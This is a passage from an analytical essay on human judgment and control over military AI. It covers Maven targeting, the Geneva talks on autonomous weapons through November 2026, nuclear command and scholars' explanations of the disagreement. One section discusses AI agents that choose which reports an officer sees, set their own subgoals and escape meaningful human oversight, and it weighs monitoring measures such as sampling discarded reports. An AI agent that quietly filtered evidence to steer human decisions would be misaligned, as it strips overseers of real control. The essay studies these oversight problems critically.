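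These accounts rely heavily on anonymous sources, but they could all be true. Maven may have recommended a site from an old record and warned that the record was old, and a person may have approved the strike anyway. That would be almost the opposite of automation bias, because the person would have ignored a correct warning. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a human made the final decision. If so, the strike satisfied any rule that requires a person to approve each target. A rule requiring someone to check recent images before anyone approves a target would have been much more likely to save the children.

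Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review each target. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that doesn't measure the time per review, because many people worked at once and had prepared some targets beforehand. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on civilian harm, worried more about whether anyone checks afterward. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures will make the same mistakes faster.

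US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). This is reasonable, because a program that compared every target with public maps could flag a school in seconds and, unlike a tired analyst, would check the thousandth target as thoroughly as the first. But someone would still need the time and authority to stop the strike.

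Evidence that targeting software spares civilians is still missing. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American experiments with AI in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased, with no evidence that AI reduced it. This doesn't show that Maven caused the increase, because civilian harm can also rise when an army attacks more often or in different places.

If people approved the targets in Gaza and Iran, as both armies' procedures required, none of this software was an autonomous weapon. A rule that covered only autonomous weapons could therefore forbid the two-hour radar patrol over an empty desert and still allow an officer to approve the bombing of a family home after 20 seconds. Humanitarian law applies to both and requires doing everything feasible to verify a target, but it sets no minimum review time.

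### Agents that choose what the officer sees

Goldfarb and Lindsay assumed that someone has to tell a machine precisely what to look for, but AI agents have weakened that assumption. An agent combines a language model with tools, such as databases and sensors, and a memory of what it has done. It can take an instruction in ordinary words, work out the steps and carry them out. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) argues that when armies use such agents to combine intelligence and manage a battle, they move initiative and interpretation from people to software. The "kill chain" is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

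In one of her examples, a commander asks which of several trucks might be carrying a hostage. Older software could have helped only if a programmer had foreseen the question. An agent might find that three cameras recorded a patch of blue like the hostage's clothes, then name the most likely truck and give its reasons. It could also decide for itself whether to send another sensor or consult a person. Even if its instructions specify when to consult someone, its language model has to interpret them.

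Davidovic also worries about agents that set their own goals and act on memory. An agent with orders to keep control of the air over a sector will set smaller goals for itself and reorder them when a new aircraft appears. It may treat a quiet area as dangerous because it has stored a record of a similar pattern before an ambush. An officer who sees it respond differently to two situations that look the same can't easily tell whether the difference comes from information the officer lacks or from an error.

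Davidovic proposes that any version of the requirement should at least make human judgment a key part of the explanation of why one target was hit and not another. Suppose an agent goes through 5,000 reports and selects 12 to show an officer, who reads them all and makes a careful decision. Davidovic would say that the main explanation for the strike lies in the 4,988 reports the officer never saw. She compares the officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because the police left out a video that proved the alibi. The prosecutor signed the charge, but anyone who wanted to know what went wrong would ask about the police.

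Davidovic argues that human judgment in building and testing the agent is not enough, because the agent changes its plans so much afterward that neither the developer's intentions nor the commander's would explain the result. People supervising the agent as it works would have too much to follow, so they would need other agents to help. They would then be judging whether the monitoring worked rather than whether to attack the truck.

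A more serious difficulty is that commanders have always relied on what other people chose to show them. No general reads every intercepted message, and the police in Davidovic's example are human. Her argument shows that the important judgment often happens before the final decision, but this was already true when analysts did the work. When an agent makes the selection instead, nobody can be asked to defend it. Still, an agent can record what it discards, and an officer could have staff check a random 50 of those reports. This wouldn't replace an analyst who could defend the selection, but it might reveal an agent that regularly discarded evidence of civilians. Davidovic's claim that the risk probably can't be mitigated is therefore stronger than her argument supports.

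She acknowledges that there is no public evidence of language-model agents in her main example, Anduril's battle-management software Lattice. But in its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Days later, its Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that would let commanders direct groups of unmanned vehicles in plain language.

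Davidovic thinks some of these agents can't justifiably be used but considers a ban unrealistic. She wants more testing, safety rules in fixed code that no language model interprets, and limits on how far human judgment can be from the outcome. She also wants governments to rely less on human judgment where it can't be effective, because a final signature there is "window-dressing" that distracts from better protections. That advice suits people who want human judgment mainly for safety. Asaro, who thinks the law assigns the decision to people, would more likely conclude that armies shouldn't use the agents at all.

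### Code that finds its own targets

Malicious software can resemble an autonomous weapon more closely than Maven does. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, spread to roughly 100,000 computers but did physical harm only where it found industrial controllers set up in a particular way. In effect, it had a very narrow target profile, and its designers had made their judgment long before it reached any particular machine.

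The NotPetya malware had no such limits. Russian military intelligence released it in 2017 through Ukrainian accounting software, according to the American and British governments. It spread around the world within hours, crippled the shipping company Maersk, and caused about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate. A person had decided to release it, but nobody could then limit where it went.

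Lawyers also disagree about when the rules on attacks apply to cyber operations. An operation that destroys a centrifuge probably counts as an attack under humanitarian law, but some states doubt that one that wipes a company's records does if it causes no physical damage. On that view, a commander might not have to assess proportionality before wiping the records.

Speed is a stronger reason for automation in cyber defense than in most other parts of war, since an intrusion can spread faster than anyone can read an alert. Blocking hostile traffic automatically is fairly uncontroversial, but striking back is much riskier. In 2014 Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor, told Wired that the US National Security Agency was developing a program called MonsterMind that could strike back without human involvement. He objected that attackers route their traffic through other countries,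 so the program might hit an innocent one. A human analyst can also blame the wrong country, but usually has time to consider why that country would attack.

### The decision to go to war

Automatic retaliation could start a war that no government had chosen. *AI and the Decision to Go to War* (Erskine and Miller, 2024) introduced a collection of research on how AI may affect such decisions, and their *Computer says, "war"* (2026) introduced a second. Erskine and Miller think scholars have concentrated too much on the battlefield. Different law applies to starting a war than to fighting one. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force except in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization.

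Erskine and Miller see two ways for AI to affect the decision. Systems might act without leaders deciding, for example if an automated defense answered a cyberattack, or if underwater drones from rival navies reacted to each other until one fired. Or software might advise leaders who still make the decision. Intelligence agencies already use AI to gather and analyze material that reaches leaders, and companies have reportedly tested programs that predict other countries' attacks.

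Their research project covers four complications. Machines may displace human judgment and cause unintended escalation. Leaders may trust a program's advice too readily. They may be unable to explain a war to their citizens or other states if they can't say how the program reached its conclusion. Using these systems may gradually change how governments make decisions.

Erskine and Miller fear that a chatbot's fluent answers will persuade leaders that it has weighed the ethics of a war. They write that language models "always make things up", and that the result sometimes happens to match reality. This is a poor description of current models, which can search for evidence and produce proofs that a computer can check. But leaders could defer too much even to an accurate system. Suppose a system correctly estimates a 70% chance that a neighbor will invade within a month. The government could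 strike first, mobilize its army, offer talks or wait. Even with the forecast, it would have to judge how many lives each risk is worth.

The umbrella analogy also fails because mobilizing an army may provoke the invasion that a program predicted, while carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, Brenner (2026) expects AI to improve short-term political forecasts but not to eliminate strategic surprise, partly because adversaries deceive and officials politicize intelligence.

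In *The More Dismal Science*, Lindsay (2024) describes the "pinnacle of judgment" in strategy as deciding what is worth killing and dying for. He points out that machines may make such decisions harder for the other side to read. A government that sends soldiers shows that it is willing to suffer for its aims. If it sends drones instead, the enemy can't tell whether it chose them because they work well or because it won't accept casualties. An enemy who suspects that it won't accept casualties may attack civilians to find out.

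Leaders still shouldn't ignore software, because human judgment about war has often been terrible. American and British leaders, for example, invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons it didn't have. A program that set out the strongest evidence against their assumptions could have been useful, if they had considered it. Requiring a person to decide also means little unless it's clear which person. In many countries the law gives the legislature a part in the decision, and an automatic response would exclude legislators as well as generals.

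### Five missiles and a promise

The best-known example of human judgment in nuclear war is that of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel who could not launch anything himself. On September 26, 1983, he was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when satellite warnings indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He had a few minutes to report, and he told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he later said he had thought the odds were about even. He didn't trust the new system, ground radar hadn't confirmed the launches, and he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the warnings.

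Petrov may not have prevented a war, since his superiors could also have doubted the warning. But his case shows that a person can ask whether an attack makes sense, as well as read the data. He was right to doubt his computer, although the officers on the Vincennes had trusted theirs too little. His reasoning would have misled him if the Americans really had begun with five missiles.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. States that had argued for a decade over autonomous weapons found this principle fairly easy to accept.

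The most important reason is probably that leaders don't want to hand this power to anyone else, whether a machine or a general. They also give up little by making the promise. A navy under missile attack may need to make dozens of decisions in a minute, but no country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, so asking one person to decide doesn't slow anything down. A state with missiles on submarines can retaliate even after absorbing an attack, which reduces the advantage of launching faster. Every government also has reason to fear an accidental launch, by its own side as much as by the enemy. By contrast, an army that accepts a limit on radar-hunting munitions gives up something it could use now.

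The Lima promise covers only control over the final decision, not the warnings and options that reach a leader. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and once officers have detected and assessed it, a president might have less than ten minutes to decide. If software has identified the attack, estimated its size and ranked the responses, the president keeps complete control but may have almost no independent basis for judgment. The United States went further in 2022, when it promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. That would cover someone in Petrov's position, although that person might only pass on what the software concluded.

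The promise also doesn't specify which human decides. By most accounts, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that a few officers in a deep bunker could order a nuclear strike if an attack had killed the leadership. Its designers considered a fully automatic version but left the final step to people. Under the Lima promise, those officers would have counted as human control, even if they had no contact with anyone outside and had only sensor readings to judge what had happened.

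The promise also does not cover conventional weapons that could start a nuclear war. If an autonomous underwater vehicle attacked a submarine that carried nuclear missiles, the submarine's country might have to decide within minutes whether the attack was the start of an attempt to disarm it. A human would still make that decision, but in a crisis that a machine had created. The promise is not a treaty, and no one can inspect the software in another country's command bunker.

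In late 2025 the United Nations General Assembly passed a resolution by a large majority on the risks of using AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The United States, Russia, Britain and France did not support it. The resolution covered the whole command system, including the early-warning work that Petrov did, not just the final order to launch.

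## Negotiating the words in Geneva, 2014 to 2026

Since 2014, the parties to the CCW have been trying to agree on wording for autonomous weapons similar to the one-sentence promise Biden and Xi made about nuclear weapons. dig.watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks to a 2013 decision to hold an informal meeting of experts. A formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) took over in 2017. The GGE works by consensus, so its texts contain only wording that no government blocked. Many delegations began by asking for "meaningful human control" and have had to accept weaker wording.

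### Responsibility first

The GGE's first important result was a list of 11 guiding principles, which the CCW parties endorsed in November 2019. Under one of them, people must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Under another, "human-machine interaction" should ensure that armies use weapons lawfully. This interaction can take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, and how much there should be depends on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities.

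These principles were fairly easy to accept because neither requires anyone to judge a strike. A state could hold its officers responsible for everything their drones did and still let the drones choose every target. "Human-machine interaction" could mean approving each target or writing a target profile three years before a strike.

In 2023 the GGE went a little further, agreeing that "control" was needed to comply with IHL and that states should, when necessary, limit a weapon's targets and the area and duration of its use. But it left out the word "human" before "control", and delegations argued over almost the same omission in 2026.

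### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

Later in 2023 the CCW parties asked the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The elements could therefore become a treaty, a political declaration or nothing. The GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined governments' proposals in a "rolling text" in 2024 and kept revising it.

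By May 2025 the rolling text included the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is close to the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" and open to interpretation in the same way. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked delegations whether using the phrase meant they accepted that people could sometimes exercise judgment indirectly, for example before a weapon selects its target. The commander of the two-hour radar patrol exercised judgment in this way.

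Reaching Critical Will reported in January 2026 that the chair had since moved the phrase from a part of the text on existing humanitarian law to a part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. This probably suited both governments that deny the law already requires human judgment and governments that want a new rule requiring it.

In GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated December 18, the phrase came with five measures that states "should" take:

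- A human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command.
- The people responsible for using the weapon can anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- The weapon cannot significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.
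- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter, and armies use it only against "military objects".

The radar patrol would probably have complied, because the commander set the target type, area and time, and the munition couldn't change its instructions. The munition wouldn't have needed a radio link if it destroyed itself at the end of the two hours. The fifth measure may have been the strictest because, read literally, it would have stopped armies from aiming these weapons at people.

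### Which word comes first

At the GGE's last session under this mandate, held from August 31 to September 4, 2026, the chair proposed reversing the phrase to "control and human judgment". The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows how much the order mattered to delegates.

Israel's delegate supported the change because the old phrase, taken as a single concept, suggested that people had to keep controlling a weapon while it operated. In Israel's view, people could instead exercise judgment in designing a weapon, planning the mission and activating the weapon. Britain's delegate argued that individual humans are only one part of how armed forces control their actions, and that the essential thing is for people to use their judgment in applying the law.

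Pakistan's delegate replied that people carry out every control measure, since they define the area, limit the time and choose the target profile. The delegate warned that if only judgment is called human, readers might conclude that a machine can control itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) had also asked the GGE to apply "human" to both words. China preferred the old word order too, although it considered control the central issue and judgment a part of it. Norway and Belgium reminded the others that "human judgment and control" was already a concession.

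The reordering probably did less harm than its opponents feared, because the chair explained in the next sentence that humans exercise the control, "directly or indirectly". But that sentence started a more important argument. In it, the chair added that humans could exercise control this way provided they determined, from the attack's anticipated effects, that using the weapon would comply with IHL.

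Pakistan's delegate objected that a state could satisfy the paragraph by making this determination in good faith, even if it had no way to restrain the weapon afterward. Norway's delegate added that a determination before activation is not always enough, because the duty of constant care requires people to reassess when circumstances change. Ireland proposed also requiring people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" for as long as the weapon operates.

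Singapore's delegate thought this contradicted the idea of autonomy and would be impossible in air defense, where missiles arrive within seconds. Finland's delegate pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return, and that an autonomous weapon's own software might call off an attack when a person no longer could. Norway's answer, more modest than its critics assumed, was that if the law requires a judgment at some moment, people must be able to act on it at that moment.

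Israel objected to the chair's sentence for the opposite reason. Its delegate said that IHL doesn't require a human determination for each use of a weapon, and proposed wording that would require only a lawful result.

These proposals would affect the radar patrol differently. Israel's wording would require only that the strike be lawful. The chair's sentence would also require the commander to have judged beforehand that it would be lawful. Ireland's wording would require some way to act on the news if the commander learned an hour into the patrol that a family had stopped beside the radar. A munition without a radio link would not meet that requirement unless its software could recognize the family and hold off, and even then the commander wouldn't be giving effect to anything.

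The American delegate acknowledged the concern about long gaps between human judgment and the strike, and proposed a measure to redirect, suspend or cancel an attack "to the extent feasible". The measure's effect would depend on whether "feasible" refers to the weapon an army has chosen or to the weapons it could have chosen. If it refers only to the chosen weapon, an army could avoid the duty by buying munitions without a communications link.

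### Duties or a menu

Delegates also disagreed about whether states should have to take the measures. The ICRC's representative called them a minimum that already reflected military practice, and argued that making them optional would leave them meaningless because they set no maximum area or time. Australia's delegate could not support wording that required them in all circumstances, and Israel's delegate wanted to add "where appropriate".

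The United States delegate said that three measures are always necessary: using the weapons within a responsible chain of command, assessing their anticipated effects, and limiting the harm to civilians. He thought the chair's draft was too weak on the third, because it required only that people be able to limit the effects, while the law requires them to do so as necessary. But he thought that self-destruction and the ability to intervene are sometimes not feasible.

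Norway's delegate called the chair's introductory sentence "quite clever" because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Pakistan's delegate wanted them to be mandatory but was willing to accept this wording rather than let states pick and choose from the list. The wording helped the GGE reach consensus, but a lawyer advising a commander cannot use it to determine whether the measures are compulsory.

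### From December to September

On September 3 the chair circulated a revised draft, and the GGE adopted its report the following day. The chair had removed a paragraph under which states "shall refrain" from making, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. In a second session transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explains that he did so because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal.

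The table compares the December draft with the wording that came out of the final session. The last two rows describe the chair's proposals during that week.

| Subject | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main phrase | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Law it serves | International law, "in particular IHL" | International law applicable in armed conflict |
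| How people exercise control | Not specified as direct or indirect | Specified, with the chair's drafts allowing either |
| Manufacture and transfer | States "shall refrain" if the weapon cannot comply with IHL | Deleted |
| Effects of the weapon | Commanders and operators understand them | People can understand them |
| Number of attacks | Listed among the limits | Removed from the list |
| Use only against "military objects" | A separate measure | No longer a separate measure |

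The term "context-appropriate" was not very important. The chair's drafts replaced it with a sentence about the operational context and the weapon's characteristics and capabilities, taken almost word for word from the 2019 principles, so after seven years of talks the GGE was back to the same list of factors.

The change in the reference to law is harder to assess. Human Rights Watch had welcomed the broader wording because it covered human rights law. Norway's delegate thought a similar American proposal meant much the same as the broader wording, since human rights law can also apply during a war. States that deny this will probably read the new wording more narrowly.

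The risk in the sentence about understanding is easier to see. The chair changed it because it is difficult for a state to ensure that someone has understood a weapon, and easier to ensure that they are able to. But anyone with the right training could have understood Patriot's weaknesses in 2003, and its crews hadn't had that training. A commander needs to have understood the weapon before launching it.

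Removing the limit on the number of attacks would matter most for large groups of weapons. Suppose a commander sends 50 munitions to search a province for radars. If each authorization covered only five strikes and all 50 munitions found a target, someone would have to renew the authorization nine times. Norway's delegate wanted the limit for this reason, though he accepted that the broader term "scale of operation" already covered it. Denmark welcomed the limit's removal.

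The adopted report included the measures in paragraph 36. Among them was a limit on changes to a weapon's mission parameters, which the chair had reworded to refer to "material" changes. The following week, the chair called the report "a monumental result", according to the transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate said its ambition was "quite below our expectations" and complained that a few delegations had brought major changes at the last minute. Morales (2026) similarly concluded in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas*, published in the Spanish newspaper Público, that the text defined the weapons but diluted control over them.

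The United States, Russia, China and Israel have now all accepted a text that calls for human judgment as well as control, which the 2019 principles did not explicitly do. But the final session removed or softened most of the details that an army could have used to recognize when it had failed to exercise that judgment and control.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Paragraph 25 describes the lethal autonomous weapon systems that this applies to. Each combines one or more weapons with technological components "operating together", and can find, choose and attack a target by itself "in a way that results in loss of life".

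The December draft had instead described a "functionally integrated combination". Aurel Sari, writing for EJIL:Talk!, uses the example of a military weather station to explain the difference. The station can send useful data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station is not functionally integrated with the missiles. It might still be "operating together" with them. The chair said that the new wording meant the same thing and avoided terms that delegates understood differently, but Sari doubts that the two phrases are equivalent.

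Sari is more concerned about networks in which one sensor finds a target, a program checks it and any of several drones attacks it. The components can change from one strike to the next, so nobody may be able to say in advance exactly what the weapon system consists of. The definition also depends on capability, so a sensor or program might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could contribute to such an attack. States might then have to give it the legal review required for new weapons, and he finds it unclear whether they intended that.

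This looseness could also be useful. As the use of Maven in Iran showed, software that selects targets can matter as much as the weapon that hits them. If a headquarters linked such software directly to drones, it would be odd to review the drones but not the software. But the same reading might also cover the weather station, which does not need to be reviewed for compliance with proportionality.

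Before the adoption, the chair put several understandings on record. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the definition doesn't depend on a system's purpose or main function, and that the GGE had considered and rejected proposals to make it do so. A loitering munition that can attack without approval therefore falls within the definition even if its operators always approve its strikes. This partly solves the problem that Bode and Watts found, since an inspector can examine what a munition can do more easily than how a crew used it.

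The chair also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets", meaning targets that the people planning or carrying out an attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If a commander identifies one convoy and sends a munition to destroy any truck in it, the munition may fall outside the definition, even though nobody chose which truck to hit. The American directive makes a similar distinction.

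Delegates agreed that paragraph 25 is only a working description, which later negotiators may change. Sari expects the questions it leaves open to come up again when they do.

### The same law, read two ways

Turkey's delegate made a long statement just before the adoption so that her government could join the consensus without accepting more than it wanted to. Turkey understood the references to control and human judgment as neither creating legal standards beyond existing IHL nor requiring constant direct control. It read "must" in the report as referring only to duties that a state already had, and Turkey is not a party to the 1977 treaty that sets out many of the rules on attacks. It also held that a weapon could navigate and protect itself autonomously within mission parameters that a human had authorized, and that the GGE's work should never become the basis for a binding treaty.

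The ICRC agrees with some of this. Its representative told the GGE that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over a weapon, and that the duty to control a weapon's effects is not a new standard. But the ICRC thinks existing law already requires a great deal, including that users be able to anticipate, direct and limit the effects of each attack. Turkey's statement leaves each government to decide how much the law requires of it. Two states could therefore agree that the report added nothing to IHL and still disagree about whether the radar patrol was lawful.

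The ICRC also wants states to go beyond existing law. Since 2021 it has proposed a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain, as well as those that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, the treaty would limit targets, place, duration and scale, and require that humans be able to supervise them and intervene in time. ICRC (2026) repeated the call for binding rules in March.

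The December draft included something like the first ban, since it prohibited using the weapons when users could not anticipate and limit their effects as IHL requires. It had no explicit equivalent of the second. The measure on "military objects" came closest, but it only said what states "should" do. During the final session, the ICRC asked the GGE to restore a restriction to military objectives by nature, such as radars and tanks, because an object like a bus may be civilian again by the time a weapon reaches it.

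A ban on targeting people would settle several of scholars' arguments about dignity and surrender without defining judgment. It would still allow the radar munition as long as commanders aimed it at radars, even though the strike killed two soldiers. It would also prohibit weapons that some armies want, which is probably why it never came close to being included in a consensus text.

### "Elaborate", not "negotiate"

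By September 2026, more than 70 states supported using the GGE's text as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research. Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the GGE's report did not reflect all the progress made, but considered it sufficient to start negotiating a treaty. The decision lay with the CCW's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on November 16.

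Russia and the United States opposed binding rules from the start. In March, bdnews24 (2026) reported that both argued existing law was enough, though their reasons had always differed slightly. In September, the Russian delegate called human control an important way to ensure compliance with IHL, but wanted each state to choose its own form of control and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. The American delegate thought the draft report had largely succeeded in identifying prohibitions and a framework for regulation, and said that most of the remaining work was to state the law accurately. As the conference began, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that both governments looked set to oppose negotiations.

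Russia held up the first day with a dispute about observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). More than 100 states wanted a new law. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the Guardian. The talks ran through the last night and ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday, November 21.

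The final dispute was over the verb "negotiate". Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept it, so the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to opposition from both Russia and the United States. The new mandate covers 2027 and 2028 and leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding.

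In 2023 the same states asked for the elements of an instrument, and they have now asked for the instrument itself, which is some progress. Diplomats could use the mandate to write a binding protocol, but they would need the consent of Russia, which would not accept the word "negotiate", and of Turkey, which has said on record that it does not want the GGE's text to lead to a treaty.

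## How scholars explain the lack of agreement, 2016 to 2026

By November 2026 governments had endorsed "control and human judgment" without agreeing what a commander must do to exercise them. Scholars have blamed the vagueness of the words, the moral theories behind them, missing evidence, military habit and national interest. These explanations can all be partly true, but each predicts something different, so we can test them to some extent against the record of the debate.

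### A phrase that opponents could share

Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, imagines three states that all support the phrase. State X thinks a person must approve each thing the weapon does, State Y thinks a person must be able to veto it, and State Z thinks writing the program is enough control. Crootof expected this ambiguity to do some good, because international law often starts with a principle that states interpret differently. For example, states agreed that everyone has a right to life and argued later about abortion and capital punishment. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), also see value in this "constructive ambiguity", although they call the requirement as it then stood "little more than an empty box".

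At least some of the ambiguity was deliberate. Heather Roff, who developed the phrase with Richard Moyes of Article 36, recalls in CERL's *Magnifying human confusion* (2024) that Moyes privately called it a "political concept", meant to get states to discuss a ban.

Kakko (2022), in *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept*, wanted governments to accept the phrase and move on to writing rules. Kakko reproduces a list of four verbs, six qualifiers and eight nouns that delegates had used by 2018. They combine into 192 phrases, from "ensuring meaningful human control" to "preserving sufficient human supervision". Kakko thinks these all refer to much the same thing, but that "meaningful" usefully excludes a person who just presses "yes" to whatever a machine suggests.

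Vagueness made the phrase easier to agree on, which helps to explain why it spread so quickly, but it does not explain why delegates later spent days arguing over the order of the words. Kakko reports that Russia complained that the phrase politicized the discussion, and that the United States wanted to replace "human control" with "responsible governance". The CCW later adopted other wording, which Wood (2026) thinks was probably because some states found the original too political. A government that endorses an open phrase risks having someone else define it later, and campaigners for a ban had made it fairly clear how they would define this one.

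Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, blames the word "meaningful" for much of the lack of agreement and proposes replacing it with "mindful". A mindful operator pays attention and notices when tiredness or prejudice might be affecting a decision. The weapon's screen could help by requiring the operator to check another source for signs of civilians before approving an attack. After an incident, investigators would ask whether the operator had trusted or dismissed the software uncritically.

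Those are good questions, and they cover the opposite mistakes that the Patriot and Vincennes crews made. But the new adjective, "mindful", doesn't specify when someone has to be paying attention. The commander of the two-hour radar patrol could have been mindful when the munition was launched but asleep when it dived.

### Different reasons for wanting a person

Davidovic argues that people disagree because they want human judgment for different purposes: safety, responsibility, human dignity and the stability of institutions. Each purpose, she says, leads to a different view of where in an attack a person should be involved. She calls the general agreement "weak" because it is often unclear what people have agreed to. PRIO's *What kinds of human involvement are necessary* summarizes a 2025 article in which she argues that policymakers need to sort out these purposes before they can manage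 the risks.

Suppose a navy has a gun that fires at small boats once an officer approves each target. Trials show that removing the approval step would reduce wrongful attacks from 4 in 100 to 2 in 100. Someone who wants human judgment for safety should support the change. Someone who wants it so that a person is responsible might also accept the change, provided a named officer answers for the remaining errors. But someone who thinks the people in the boats are owed a human decision would object even if the error rate fell to zero. All three could have endorsed "meaningful human control" without misunderstanding it.

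In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie called concepts like this "essentially contested". His examples included art and democracy. People agree that democracy is good, but they disagree about what counts as democratic because they have different views of what makes it good, so defining the word can't settle the dispute. "Judgment" has the same problem as "meaningful". For Goldfarb and Lindsay it means deciding how good or bad each outcome would be, while for Asaro it includes a duty to deliberate before taking a life.

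Further philosophical work has not solved the problem so far. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven published their theory of meaningful human control in 2018, but Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, still described the concept as relatively vague and contested in law.

O'Connell, in *Banning Autonomous Weapons* (2023), sees two opposed outlooks behind the debate. On one, security depends on having the latest weapons, and people should reinterpret or change any norms that get in the way. On the other, security depends on respect for legal principles that rest on morality and are not open to reinterpretation. This division is a little unfair to the weapons' defenders. Crootof, for instance, doesn't want to lose the accuracy autonomous weapons could offer, but treats the existing protections of humanitarian law as a minimum that nobody may lower.

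Scholars who want human judgment for the same reason often disagree about what it requires, which suggests that moral theory is not the main cause of the disagreement. Wood and *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025), for example, are both concerned with responsibility. The 2025 paper would prohibit weapons that leave humans out of the loop but allow some that a person supervises. Wood argues that a commander who limits a weapon's targets and use beforehand can control it even if nobody can call it back. He calls some stricter definitions "bans in disguise" because no weapon could satisfy them while operating autonomously.

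Wood's example is a thermostat that learns to keep an office at whatever temperature feels like 72°F to its owner. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, which is bad for a visiting colleague with a medical condition. Wood says the owner was in control of the thermostat but forgot about the colleague. He says this would be true even if the owner could change the setting only early in the morning. That seems right if the owner knew about the visit. But if the colleague turned up unannounced at noon, the owner could not have taken the visit into account, much as the patrol commander could do nothing about a family that stopped beside the radar.

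People with very different moral theories agree about many cases. Almost everyone accepts guns that shoot down missiles, and nobody defends an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on. Differences in values explain the disputes over cases between these extremes better than the agreement on the extremes themselves.

### Facts that armies haven't published

Some of the dispute is about how well machines and people perform. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite tests in which systems based on deep learning made potentially catastrophic mistakes that a human operator would easily have noticed. Crootof expects autonomous weapons to combine distance with accuracy, which could protect civilians as well as soldiers. Both views may be right about different weapons, but without data on error rates in war, each side can assume its examples are typical.

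One way to test this explanation is to check whether scholars and institutions changed their positions as the technology improved. Machines can recognize and describe far more than they could in 2016, but the main positions have hardly changed. The United States has kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" since 2012, and Human Rights Watch has called for new law for just as long. Roff, who had left the debate for other work, wrote in 2024 that a decade of argument and technical progress had brought little clarity.

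A defender of the factual explanation could reply that better performance in laboratories doesn't show how the weapons would do in battle, so no one had a good reason to change position. This reply is fair about accuracy but weaker about human supervision, since the detailed inquiries into the Vincennes and Patriot shootings haven't brought the two sides together either. More facts would probably narrow the disagreement, especially about weapons aimed at ships or radars, but some people would object to autonomous weapons whatever the figures were.

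### Standards that come from using weapons

Bode and Huelss (2022) argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* that diplomats may be debating a standard that armies have already set. Bode and Huelss define norms as standards of appropriate behavior, distinct from law. In their example, no treaty on the use of force changed when states acquired armed drones, but some governments came to treat targeted killing as acceptable.

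Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, argues that the way armies have used air defenses with autonomous functions since the 1960s now defines what states regard as enough human control. Engineers began building in these functions because they feared that crews would be too slow to stop low-flying anti-ship missiles. Bode (2023), in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, had already criticized the public debate for treating autonomous weapons as a problem of the future.

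There is good evidence for this. Horowitz and Scharre deliberately based their definition on weapons already in use. In the 2026 talks, Singapore's delegate objected to a proposal partly because air defenses could not meet it. In effect, delegates were judging the rule by whether existing weapons could meet it.

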